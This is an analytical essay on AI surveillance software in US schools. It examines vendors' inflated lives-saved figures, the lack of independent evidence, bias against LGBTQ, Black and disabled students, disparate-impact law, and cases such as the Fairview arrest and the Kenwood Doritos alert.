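In the summer of 2016, Gaggle's reviewers began counting the lives they believed they had saved. By the following April they had counted 122 for the school year, according to *Saving Students' Lives*, a post on the company's blog (Yoegel, 2017). Railton (2019) put the number at 722 for 2018–19, and Gaggle's *Navigating an Ongoing Mental Health Crisis in Students* gives an estimated total of 5,790 for 2018 to 2023. The latest annual figure, for 2024–25, is 1,088.

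A definite written plan is enough for Gaggle to count a life as saved, so the company can add a student to the total without learning what happened to her. The count also doesn't account for what would have happened without the alert. Some students would have told a parent, and many would have survived an attempt.

Railton (2021), in *Suicide & Self-Harm*, reported that Gaggle saved 1,408 lives among 5.2 million students in 2020–21. At the national rate of 11 deaths per 100,000, about 570 people in a group that size would die by suicide in a year. If Gaggle prevented 1,408 deaths, its students would otherwise have died by suicide at about two and a half times the national rate, even if none died despite the monitoring. Many of them were in elementary school, where suicide is rare.

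The Montana figures are even harder to accept. In a March 2026 letter published by the Montana Legislature (2026), Gaggle said it protected nearly 30,000 students in the state and had helped save 17 lives in 2024–25. That is about 57 lives per 100,000 students, which is five times the national youth suicide rate and higher than even Montana's suicide rate, one of the highest in the country.

The numbers would make more sense as a count of interrupted attempts. *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program* cites surveys in which 5 to 10 percent of young people reported a suicide attempt in the past year, and most people who attempt suicide survive. Stopping 1,408 attempts is therefore plausible and would be a considerable achievement. But those attempts can't be weighed against the harm of false alarms as if they were 1,408 prevented deaths. If monitoring prevented one in 20 of the 570 expected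 suicides, it would save about 29 lives a year, roughly a fiftieth of Gaggle's figure.

GoGuardian uses a looser count than Gaggle. The company says that Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. A footnote explains that this is the number of at-risk students whom its alerts brought to schools' attention, so the estimate assumes that every one of those alerts was correct and prevented harm. Gaggle said it had saved about one life for every six imminent threats involving suicide or self-harm that it identified in 2020–21, when it identified 8,715.

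These figures also appear outside the vendors' own websites. Friedman's *Online Student Monitoring Platform Prevents Suicides* repeated the 722 figure in THE Journal, an education technology magazine. She attributed the number to Gaggle, but the headline presents the effect as established. EFF has criticised the 5,790 figure as the product of "shaky metrics they themselves designed".

### What independent researchers have found

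RAND, a US research organisation, released the main independent study, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* by Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues, in 2023 and published it in its journal in 2024. The researchers interviewed school staff, health care providers, parents and advocates about how the programs work in practice and how they affect students. They concluded that monitoring could help schools prevent suicide. According to K-12 Dive, interviewees also worried about the security of student data and the lack of oversight and research on accuracy. RAND advised districts to consult their communities and to tell students and caregivers about any monitoring.

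RAND called the study a "preliminary examination". The researchers did not compare deaths or attempts with and without monitoring, so their interviews can show that a counsellor values the alerts but not whether fewer students died. In a later essay for Time, *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide*, Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer (2024) wrote that there was little hard evidence of the systems' accuracy beyond anecdotes.

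The evidence had barely changed by 2025. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, the Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation that covered Vancouver's alerts, found no independent research showing that the software lowers suicide rates or reduces violence. GoGuardian (2023) announced that its Beacon software had reached Level IV under the Every Student Succeeds Act, a federal education law that ranks the evidence behind school programmes. Level IV, the lowest of the four levels, requires a reasoned case that a product should work and an effort to study it, but no evidence that it does.

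The evidence on violence is weaker still, because even the Beacon study covered only suicide. Gaggle says that 22,438 of its most urgent alerts from 2018 to 2023 concerned violence against others. In its letter to the senators, it quotes a message describing where a student had hidden a knife on a school bus. An adult would want to see that message, but the letter does not report what the district found. Nobody can tell from the number of alerts how many attacks would otherwise have happened. School shootings are so rare that even a large comparison of monitored and unmonitored districts would probably reveal nothing about them for many years.

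### Students who stop writing

Monitoring could also increase the danger if students who know about it stop looking for help. Student Privacy Compass, a website run by the Future of Privacy Forum, warns that fear of being watched or flagged could undermine the goal of improving students' mental health. Zoe Reiland, the former Owasso student, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, and a student who needed help might do the same.

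*New Safety Strategy Saves 70 Students* (Railton, 2019) describes a change in how students in Denver communicated. The district had monitored their email for years when a Gaggle audit found that they had stopped emailing one another and moved to Google Drive, which it didn't monitor. The district extended the monitoring to Drive in 2016. The students may simply have found Drive more convenient, and the post doesn't establish that they were avoiding surveillance. But if they were, scanning Drive would give them a reason to move again, perhaps to an app that no adult at the school can see.

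Similar concerns came up in a test of a prototype that used high school students' social media data to monitor suicide risk. *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk* reports that students and staff saw advantages in more individual support, but were less enthusiastic about wider use because they worried about handling private messages at school.

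Talmage Clubbs, Neosho's director of counselling, said that some students there instead type keywords on purpose because they don't know how else to reach anybody. Both reactions are probably common enough to matter, but a vendor's records show only the students who type keywords, because closing the laptop doesn't produce an alert.

A small deterrent effect could cancel out a real benefit. Suppose that in a district of 20,000 students, alerts save two students a year whom nobody else would have reached, but the monitoring makes 1 percent of students, or 200, stop looking for help online. If one in 100 of those 200 then dies in a crisis that a friend, a website or a helpline would have averted, the district has lost as many lives as it saved. Nobody has measured these rates. One merit of the Beacon study is that it uses county death rates, which reflect both the deaths that alerts prevent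 and those that occur because monitoring deterred students from seeking help.

### A trial that could settle it

Researchers could measure the software's effects on suicide and violence with a staggered rollout, in which every participating district gets the software but a lottery decides when. For example, 60 districts could start in four groups of 15, six months apart. At each stage, the researchers would compare districts that had started with those still waiting. The lottery would prevent selection bias, because keener or richer districts would be no more likely to start first. A national shock such as a pandemic would affect districts both with and without the software.

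Deaths are too rare to be the main outcome of a trial. At 11 deaths per 100,000 students a year, a simple trial would need about two million student-years in each arm (a student-year is one student followed for one year) to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent reduction. Detecting a 10 percent reduction would take more than 13 million.

Suicide attempts are far more common, so the trial would need only about 2,500 students in each arm to detect a fall from 8 to 6 percent in the share of students who report an attempt. These are minimum figures, and a staggered trial would need more because students in the same district tend to resemble each other. The survey would have to be anonymous and on paper, since students might not answer honestly on an account that the software scans.

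The same survey could ask whether students had avoided searching for help, and schools could count how many came to a counsellor without being summoned. Researchers could check the survey against hospital records, but they would need to count only injuries and poisonings. Counting every visit would make the software look harmful if its alerts sent more students for assessment. Schools would also need to keep the same number of counsellors before and after the switch, or the trial would partly measure the effect of hiring more staff.

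A randomised study of a school programme called Signs of Suicide (SOS) found that it reduced suicidal behaviour. Monitoring products could also be tested in a randomised study, by using a lottery to decide when each waiting school starts. The schools would lose little, since nobody yet knows whether starting earlier is better.

The main practical obstacle to testing these systems is that most secondary schools already monitor their students. Researchers could still run a trial by randomising which schools get new features first. In December 2023 Gaggle introduced a tool that scans web searches and browser inputs. The company now says the tool has uncovered 7,528 suicide-related emergencies that "would not have been detected otherwise", across nearly 500 districts. If a lottery had decided which of those districts got the tool first, researchers could have checked whether suicide attempts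 fell sooner there. GoGuardian had a similar opportunity in September 2025, when it offered schools 90 days of Beacon for free.

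## Which students bear more of the harm

Monitoring burdens some students more than others, and the difference can arise at three stages. The software may scan more of what one group writes, or flag a larger share of what it scans from that group. Once a flag reaches the school, adults may punish or report some students more readily than others.

These gaps multiply, because each stage applies only to the students who reached it through the stage before. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students, 500 write regularly on monitored devices, the software flags 10 percent of them, and the school punishes 20 percent of those flagged, so 10 students are punished. In a second group of the same size, 650 students write regularly on monitored devices (1.3 times as many), the software flags 12 percent of them (1.2 times the rate), and the school punishes 26 percent of those flagged (1.3 times the rate).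 About 20 students are punished, twice as many as in the first group, though no single step differs by more than 30 percent. Someone who audited only the software would find a ratio of 1.2 and might call it minor. Correcting the software gap completely would still leave about 1.7 times as many students punished in the second group.

The numbers are invented, because no district seems to have published all three rates. Most real evidence covers only one stage or combines the stages.

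### Who gets scanned

The software can scan more of what students write if they do their private writing on a school laptop. About six in ten Black students, a similar share of Hispanic students and seven in ten students from low-income families depend on a device from their school, according to survey figures cited in Valeska's 2026 Stanford Law Review Online essay, *Automated Student Monitoring and Equal Access to Public Education*. The essay gives no comparable figures for white or wealthier students, so the size of the gap is unclear.

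A student with her own laptop can often avoid the school's monitoring software. In a 2021 survey covered by THE Journal, 71 percent of teachers said their school monitored the devices it issued, but only 16 percent said it monitored privately owned ones. Having her own laptop helps less if the vendor scans her school account, which she may have to use on any computer. Monitoring may also be harder to avoid at poorer schools. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2023), 46 percent of teachers at Title I schools, which get extra federal money because many of their students are poor, said monitoring extended to personal devices, compared with 30 percent of other teachers.

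The hours of monitoring matter too. In *Hidden Harms*, a Center for Democracy & Technology brief on school discipline based on a 2022 survey, 76 percent of teachers at schools that monitor outside school hours said the software was used for discipline, compared with 66 percent at schools that stop at the end of the day. Schools that monitor after hours may simply be stricter. But students whose only computer belongs to the school are more likely to be writing on a school device at those hours than students who have their own.

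Some private material reaches school devices by accident. In the 2023 survey, 79 percent of Black students, 77 percent of Hispanic students and 69 percent of white students at monitored schools had plugged their phone into a school device to charge it. About half of all the students who had done so said photos, chats or other data began copying to the device automatically.

The evidence on whether disabled students are scanned more is mixed. In a survey Valeska cites, 89 percent of students with a disability plan said their school monitors them, compared with 78 percent of other students, which Valeska takes as a sign of unequal exposure. The plan is either an individualized education program (IEP), which sets out special education, or a 504 plan, which sets out accommodations. The gap may partly reflect awareness, since students with a plan were also more likely to say their school had explained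 how it monitors them (71 percent versus 56 percent). They were also more likely to use workarounds to avoid monitoring or web filters (55 percent versus 29 percent), which would reduce how much the software captures.

Valeska also cites Johnson and Jabbari, who found that Black students were four times as likely to attend the most heavily surveilled schools. Their surveillance index counts cameras, metal detectors, dress codes and similar measures, so it is more relevant to weapon detection than to software that scans essays.

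### Who gets flagged

A word list that includes "gay" will flag more of what gay students write. A trained model can learn to associate the word with risk even if nobody puts it on a list.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google studied a model trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had labelled as toxic or not. "Gay" appeared in about 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments, because people often used it as an insult. The model therefore gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences like "I am a gay man". Adding more harmless comments with such words to the training data reduced the problem.

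Dialect can have a similar effect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that models trained on widely used sets of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. The labels were part of the cause. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it probably used.

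That result is a problem for Gaggle's argument that anonymous review treats students equally. Anonymity stops a reviewer from reacting to a student's name, but it also removes information that might have helped her recognize an ordinary joke in an unfamiliar dialect. A reviewer with 12 seconds per item has little chance to work that out on her own.

Larger language models can still treat dialects differently. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compares how several models, including GPT-4, responded to texts in African American English and standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Training with human feedback had made the models less openly racist but had not removed this effect. Current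 models are much more capable, but knowing whether they do better would require repeating the test.

All three studies concern insults or hypothetical judgements, so they show that a flagging system could have this problem, but not that any particular product does. The closest evidence from a school is the Delaware counsellor's remark about unintended alerts triggered by children who speak another language at home. Vendors rarely publish tests of their own products.

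### Why equal error rates can conflict

A vendor that tested for bias would have to decide what equal treatment means, and the obvious definitions conflict when a larger share of one group is in danger. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 students, with 200 in danger in A and 100 in B. In both groups, a detector catches 80 percent of the students in danger and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

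| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students in danger | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 |
| False flags | 98 | 99 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 62% | 45% |

The detector makes errors at the same rates in both groups, yet a flag is much less likely to be correct in group B. To raise group B's precision to 62 percent without missing more children, the vendor would have to cut the false flags there from 99 to 49. But then students who were in no danger would be twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

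The vendor could also leave group B unchanged and give group A the same precision and false positive rate. The detector would then catch only about 79 of the 200 group A students in danger, instead of 160, which few people would call fair to that group.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, set out the general relationship in 2017 in a paper on software that predicts reoffending:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) / precision)

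If the share of students who are actually at risk differs between two groups, an imperfect detector cannot have the same precision, sensitivity and false positive rate for both. More accurate software can narrow these differences in performance.

The base rate of suicide attempts is higher among LGBTQ students than among their classmates. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that its alerts are correct as often for LGBTQ students as for anyone else, even if critics are right that LGBTQ students who are fine get more false alarms.

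The measure to prioritise probably depends on what happens after an alert. If a counsellor talks to the student, the worst outcome is a missed child, so equal sensitivity matters most. If the police visit the student's home, there is a strong case for equalising the false positive rate, because that rate is a student's risk of being flagged when she is in no danger.

### Who gets in trouble

The main evidence on what happens after a flag comes from CDT's surveys of high school students. The table gives the share of students at monitored schools who said each outcome had happened to them or to another student at their school because of the monitoring.

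| School year | What happened | Group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Got in trouble | Hispanic 55%, Black 48% | White 41% |
| 2021–22 | Got in trouble | LGBTQ 56% | Not LGBTQ 44% |
| 2021–22 | Police or another adult made contact over a possible crime | LGBTQ 31% | Not LGBTQ 19% |
| 2022–23 | Got in trouble for something online | LGBTQ 50% | Not LGBTQ 39% |
| 2022–23 | Someone was outed | LGBTQ 29% | Not LGBTQ 16% |
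| 2022–23 | Someone was outed | IEP or 504 plan 27% | No plan 12% |
| 2023–24 | Got in trouble | LGBTQ 55% | Not LGBTQ 41% |
| 2023–24 | Someone was outed | LGBTQ 18% | Not LGBTQ 10% |
| 2023–24 | Got in trouble for their reaction when confronted | IEP or 504 plan 33% | No plan 27% |

The figures by race come from the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2022). Only the difference between Hispanic and white students was statistically significant. The Center's brief on discipline also lists Black students among the groups with disproportionately high rates, but a gap of 48 to 41 percent is too small to support that in a survey of this size. The survey found no significant difference by race in police contact. The Center's reports on the next three school years do not break down by race which students get in trouble through monitoring,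 so the best national evidence on race is one result from 2022.

The evidence on LGBTQ students is better because the gap between them and other students has appeared in more than one survey. The 2022 survey included only 78 LGBTQ students at monitored schools, so its 12-point gap in getting into trouble could have been chance. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Out of Step* (2024), which covered the 2023–24 school year, found a 14-point gap between 296 LGBTQ students and 816 others, which is very unlikely to be chance.

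In 2022, 46 percent of LGBTQ students and 30 percent of others said that a counsellor, teacher or other adult had contacted somebody out of concern for their mental health. This gap is not necessarily a harm, because LGBTQ students are at higher risk of suicide and a system that worked well would produce a similar gap. The extra discipline is harder to justify on those grounds.

For disabled students, the problem seems to be more with how schools respond to flags than with the flags themselves. In 2023, licensed special education teachers were less likely than other teachers to report that a student had got in trouble for something done online (48 against 55 percent). But they were more likely to report that a student had got in trouble for how the student reacted when confronted about it (44 against 32 percent), and more likely to report police contact (46 against 30 percent). A student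 who panics or shouts when an administrator questions her may be punished for behaviour that comes from her disability, even if the original alert was a mistake.

### What "you or another student" can show

These percentages include students who answered yes because of something that happened to someone else, so they don't measure a student's own risk. If a school of 1,000 students outs one girl and 100 classmates hear about it, about 10 percent of the school can truthfully answer yes, but only 0.1 percent were outed. Nearly all of the 16 percent of non-LGBTQ students who said yes in 2023 must have been thinking of someone else.

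The wording can also create gaps between groups. LGBTQ students probably have more LGBTQ friends, so they would hear about more outings even if the risk to each student were the same at every school. Hispanic students may report more discipline because they attend stricter schools, rather than because any school treats them worse than their white classmates. That would still be a disparity, but it would need a different remedy.

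Several groups are also very small. Valeska's argument about disabled students relies heavily on a 2022 finding that many of them hold back what they think online because the school may be watching. Of the 48 students with physical disabilities, 67 percent said so, compared with 46 percent of students without them. Of the 92 students with learning differences, 60 percent said so, compared with 45 percent of students without them. With random samples of that size, the true figures could easily be anywhere from 54 to 80 percent for the first group and from 50 to 70 percent for the second.

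The larger disability samples in later surveys have another weakness. In the most recent survey, by Laird and colleagues, 394 of 1,026 students (38 percent) said they had an IEP or a 504 plan. Nationally, about 15 percent of public school students have an IEP, and a few percent more have a 504 plan. Either the survey reached an unusual group of students or many respondents misunderstood the question.

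A district could avoid most of these problems by counting its own alerts and recording what followed each one, broken down by students' race and disability. It would have to be more careful with sexual orientation, because keeping a list of LGBTQ students, even to protect them, would create a risk of outing them, which is one of the harms the district would be trying to measure.

### Being outed

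Even a correct alert can out a student, revealing their sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. Suppose a boy writes to a friend that he wants to die because his father would throw him out for being gay. The software is right to flag the message, and the alert would count as a success in calculating precision. But a counsellor who reads the message to his father over the phone may make the boy less safe.

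In 2022, 13 percent of all students at monitored schools, and 29 percent of LGBTQ students, said that monitoring had outed somebody. The figure for LGBTQ students was 29 percent again in 2023 and fell to 18 percent in 2023–24. For other students it fell from 16 to 10 percent over the same period, so LGBTQ students remained about 1.8 times as likely to report an outing. Some vendors removed LGBTQ terms from their word lists during this period, which might explain part of the fall, though the surveys cannot show that. For 2024–25, Laird and colleagues list outing among the harms that "remain significant issues" and have not become more common, but they give no figure for it. They don't break down the other harms by race, disability or LGBTQ identity.

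Students and parents disagree about what a school should do when monitoring reveals that a student may be LGBTQ. In the 2022 survey, 53 percent of students thought the school should tell nobody, as did 70 percent of LGBTQ students. Among parents, 39 percent agreed, but about a quarter wanted the school to tell the student's parents, compared with about one in ten students.

In the most recent survey, roughly a quarter of teachers said their school requires staff to notify the family if a student asks to use a different name or pronouns. If an alert revealed such a request, this policy could leave a counsellor little discretion. The student might have told one friend in a chat she thought was private, and staff would then have to tell her family, the people she was most careful to keep it from.

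### Disabled students and Section 504

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids organisations that receive federal money, including public school districts, from discriminating against disabled people. Valeska, a law professor, argues that districts can break this law both in how they monitor students and in how they respond to alerts.

The argument about responses rests on schools' existing duty to evaluate any student who may need special education or related services because of a disability. Schools cannot ignore evidence of that need. One search about self-harm is ambiguous, but a series of distressed searches could be such evidence, and a school that responded only with a suspension or a call to the police would be ignoring it. In nonbinding guidance from 2022, the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights warned that a school may also violate Section 504 if its threat-assessment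 team fails to coordinate with the staff responsible for a disabled student's plan.

Districts could reply that monitoring serves the purposes of Section 504 by finding troubled students whom nobody had noticed. Valeska answers that if alerts are good evidence about a student's mental health, as this defence implies, the district cannot treat them as purely disciplinary.

The other argument concerns students who never trigger an alert. Valeska imagines a student with an anxiety and depressive disorder who has to use her school account to get online and to message staff. She wants to write to her counsellor about suicidal thoughts, but she doesn't because she knows that those words will set off the software and that other people may see her message. The district offers counselling to everyone, but its monitoring has made counselling harder to reach for a student who needs it because of her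 disability. Federal regulations require schools to give disabled students an equal opportunity to benefit from services, including counselling, and bar "methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect.

The main obstacle is *Alexander v. Choate*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision. Tennessee had cut the number of hospital days its Medicaid programme covered from 20 a year to 14. Disabled patients objected that they were more likely to need longer stays. The Court assumed, without deciding, that Section 504 covers at least some unintended effects, but it ruled for Tennessee because disabled patients could use the same 14 days as everyone else and so had "meaningful access" to the benefit. A district could make a similar argument about its accounts, since every student uses them on the same terms and under the same monitoring.

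Valeska replies that Tennessee limited the amount of a benefit, while monitoring creates an obstacle to receiving one. A federal appeals court drew on that distinction in 2008, when it ruled that American banknotes, all the same size and texture, denied blind people meaningful access to the currency.

The comparison is helpful but inexact, because a blind person cannot tell a $5 note from a $20 note by touch, whereas the student in the example could walk into the counsellor's office. A court would want evidence that monitoring deters disabled students from seeking help, and that it deters them more than others. The survey of 48 and 92 students is weak evidence for that, especially since nearly half of the students without disabilities also said they held back. The argument about responses seems stronger, because it rests on a specific duty and doesn't require measuring a chilling effect.

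Some of Valeska's remedies would be worthwhile even if the legal theory failed, and a district could adopt them without ending its monitoring. It could give a student with a documented disability an unmonitored way to contact counselling staff, and keep searches related to her disability out of her disciplinary record. It could also decide in advance who must see an alert before anyone uses it for discipline.

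### What remains of disparate-impact law

Whether disabled students can sue over unintended effects depends on where they live. The federal appeals court that covers Washington State allows these disparate-impact claims under Section 504, but the one that covers Tennessee does not. A student in Vancouver, Washington, could bring a claim that a court would reject at the outset if she lived in the Tennessee town where police jailed the eighth-grader over her joke. In June 2025, the Supreme Court made Section 504 suits against schools somewhat easier nationwide. It ruled in *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* that students need not prove bad faith or gross misjudgement, as some courts had required, but it did not settle whether they can sue over disparate impact.

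Students who object to racial disparities have fewer options. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, and federal regulations long extended that ban to practices with a disparate impact. But in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals cannot sue to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

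Federal agencies have since largely withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give it a low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations. The Education Department has separate regulations, which matter more for schools, but it closed seven of its twelve regional civil rights offices in March 2025. A family that files a federal complaint today about a neutral monitoring rule with unequal effects has little reason to expect an investigation.

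Families can still sue over intentional discrimination, so a word list that names a protected group carries more legal risk than a model that unintentionally misreads a dialect. Some states go further than federal law. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003, for example, lets people sue public bodies over policies with a racially discriminatory effect. To win, families would need to know how many students of each race the software had flagged and what the school did next, but few districts have published even the total number of students flagged.

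## How an alert reaches the police or a psychiatric hold

Most alerts probably go no further than the school and the parents. Those that reach the police may come from a principal, a reviewer at the vendor or an officer who works at the school. In some cases, state law requires that person to report the alert.

### Who makes the call

An alert probably reaches the police most often because a school official reads it, finds it alarming, and phones them or tells the school resource officer, a police officer who works at the school. The official can first consider what she knows about the student and decide not to call. Tennessee's 2023 reporting law removes that choice for threats of mass violence against a school.

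Vendors' staff sometimes call the police themselves, as Gaggle's do when a child seems to be in imminent danger and they cannot reach the district. The reviewer has never met the child, but at two in the morning the alternative may be to do nothing, so calling is easy to defend as a last resort. Social media companies also report some young users to the police without going through a school.

Police can also receive the alerts themselves. In a 2022 brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology, 37 percent of teachers at monitored schools said their school sends alerts to law enforcement outside school hours. Some of them may have been guessing, because in the Center's 2024–25 survey only 39 percent of teachers at monitored schools said the monitoring continued outside school hours at all. Unless after-hours monitoring was much more common in 2022, the 37 percent figure would mean that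 nearly every school that monitored after hours sent its alerts to the police.

The police are on duty when counsellors are asleep, but an officer who knocks on a door at 11 p.m. may know only the student's name and one flagged sentence. Elizabeth Laird, a director at the Center, told Lurye that monitoring has "routinized law enforcement access and presence in students' lives", including at home. In the 2022 brief, 65 percent of general education teachers and 78 percent of special education teachers were concerned about police taking part in monitoring and reviewing what students do online.

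Among parents who were very familiar with their school's privacy policies, 75 percent were comfortable with police involvement, compared with 41 percent of those who were neutral or unfamiliar. This counts against critics who expect informed families to object. Perhaps the first group had read a policy that limited the police to emergencies, or perhaps they trusted their schools more.

### How many students the police contact

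In the 2022 brief, 44 percent of teachers said they knew of a student whom police had contacted because of information from monitoring. The Center's 2023 figure was 38 percent.

As with the Center's student surveys, neither number measures the share of students affected, because every teacher at a school may know about the same case. If every school had 800 students and the police had contacted one student at 44 percent of schools, they would have contacted about one student in 1,800.

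The overall figure of 44 percent also depends on the mix of teachers in the survey. Half of the special education teachers knew of a case, compared with 37 percent of the others, so special education teachers must have made up roughly half of the sample, far more than their share of the profession. If they had made up 15 percent, the same answers would give an overall figure of about 39 percent. The Center may have counted anyone who teaches disabled students as a special education teacher, in which case the sample could be less unusual than it looks.

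Contact with the police can help a child as well as harm one. This survey would count both the officer who reached Madi after she had taken about 15 pills and the officers who strip-searched a 13-year-old over a joke.

### Fairview, Tennessee

The 13-year-old was an eighth-grader at Fairview Middle School. One morning in August 2023 she was chatting with friends through a function tied to her school email account, which Gaggle monitored. Her friends teased her by calling her Mexican, which she is not, and then one of them asked about her plans for Thursday. She replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's."

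Gaggle flagged the message, and she was arrested the same morning. According to the lawsuit her parents later filed against the school system, they could not speak to her until the next day. Her mother, Lesley Mathis, told Lurye that the girl had not known why they stayed away. The girl later told her, "I thought you hated me." A court put the girl under house arrest for eight weeks, required a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

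The sentence names a day, a group of people and an intention to kill them, so a careful human reviewer who saw only that line might well have sent it on. Anyone who read the messages just before it would have seen why she wrote it and had good reason to doubt that she was planning an attack.

Tennessee's law leaves little time for that kind of reading. It covers threats of mass violence against a school, and the girl's message didn't mention a school, so it isn't clear that the duty to report applied. But an official who must report threats "immediately" has a strong reason to call the police before working out what she meant, which leaves police officers to work it out while she is in a cell.

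Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school system had misused the product. He said the software is meant to find early warning signs so that adults can step in before a problem reaches law enforcement. Amy Bennett of Lightspeed Systems similarly says her company's software helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive".

Patterson has a point, since Gaggle did not arrest anyone and a counsellor could have handled the same alert in ten minutes. But a company that sells threat detection to a Tennessee school can check what state law requires. If officials there must report every threat of mass violence to the police, then police referral is part of how the product works in that state, whatever Gaggle intended. Gaggle could at least include the surrounding conversation with any alert that might trigger this duty.

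The girl eventually got something like the "teachable moment" that Patterson wished for. Her mother, Mathis, said teachers at the alternative school let students talk about their feelings every day without judging them. Two years later, the girl was still terrified of running into one of the officers who had arrested her.

### Polk County and the Baker Act

An alert about suicide can also lead to a psychiatric examination without the child's consent. Florida's Baker Act lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. In Polk County, officers told the school board that the safety programme's nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years had led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under the Act.

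That is about 18 a year, and at least 14 percent of the alerts. The percentage is surprisingly high, because only about 6 percent of the incidents that Gaggle sends to districts nationally belong to its most urgent category. Either the safety programme received mainly the worst alerts, or officers were sending children to hospital over messages that Gaggle had not rated as urgent.

The total of 72 does not show how many of the children needed to go. The officers would have reported the same number whether clinicians kept 60 of them for treatment or sent 60 home the same day. An early discharge would not prove that the examination was a mistake, because a crisis can pass in a few hours. The total also does not show whether a counsellor had talked to each child first, or whether a parent would have been willing to take the child to a doctor that evening.

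Those details matter because the examination itself can do harm. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember it as "a really traumatic and damaging experience" that did not help with their mental health care. Boyd represents one side of this debate, and a child who survived because of an examination might also remember it as traumatic. But if he is right, the cost formula should treat a hold like a police visit and require much stronger evidence for it than for a conversation with a counsellor. The evidence may have been overwhelming for some of the 72 children, and a district could find out by recording what the clinicians decided.

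### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

In the best-documented case of an alert that went wrong, police handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student in the Baltimore area, after a camera-based weapon detector flagged his bag of chips as a gun. Omnilert, a Virginia company, made the detector.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the district's timeline of the evening. Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos* (2026) describes the account in a complaint that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026. No court has yet ruled on the complaint's allegations.

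| Time | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| About 6:30 p.m. | Four students wait outside the school for a ride home after football practice | Complaint |
| 7:04 | Omnilert sends an alert | District |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review the images and cancel the alert | District |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct because school is over | District |
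| By 7:21 | Six police cars surround the students | Complaint |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | District |

By both accounts, the police arrived at least 15 minutes after the reviewers cancelled the alert, though the accounts differ by two minutes on the arrival time.

The complaint is the main source for what the officers did next. According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the complaint alleges that eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and the other boys' backpacks. The supposed weapon was a bag of Doritos that the football coach had handed out after practice. One officer allegedly said "AI is not the best". Another allegedly told the students, who are Black, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

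The complaint also includes a message in which the principal, Catherine Smith, allegedly told staff afterwards that a patrol car had come through and that "It was a bag of chips", followed by four laughing emojis.

### Why the principal called

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and reported in late 2025. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, gives a detailed account of the findings.

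Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. Only the district's central safety staff were supposed to act on it, either by validating it and notifying the police or by cancelling it. The district says everyone else gets these notifications "for awareness purposes". Smith, who was in that second group, opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text message announcing the cancellation.

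Smith told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to the police, who told her they had cleared the school grounds. The complaint, however, alleges that she "never acknowledged the Alert's cancelation" and took no steps to check whether the alert was still active. It also alleges that she sent a screenshot to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. Whether her attempt to reach safety staff counts as such a step depends on whether she made it before or after she contacted the officer.

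Either way, her reaction is understandable. She had an image from her own school that software had marked as a possible gun, and students were still outside. The district had given her this alarming image but no task except to be aware of it. The district said principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but it had no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not confirm this.

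The picture was also more ambiguous than "bag of chips" suggests. The inspector general found that the software had reacted mainly to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. An Omnilert spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image were to blame. When police showed Allen the picture, he did not think it looked like a gun.

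The inspector general reported no sign of racial bias in the software, reasoning that it analyzes moving objects and does not use a person's race or gender. That reasoning does not rule out bias, because a detector that doesn't use race can still make more mistakes about some people than others, for instance if it has trouble separating a dark object from a dark hand in poor light. A proper test would be to film people with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same places and count the false alerts. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police if the boys had been white, which no finding about the software can answer.

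### How often the cameras are right

The inspector general's report also contains some of the few public figures on how a weapon detector performs in schools. Omnilert's staff review what the software flags before anyone in the district sees it. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that they filtered out 96 percent of the flagged objects. Of the alerts they forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police.

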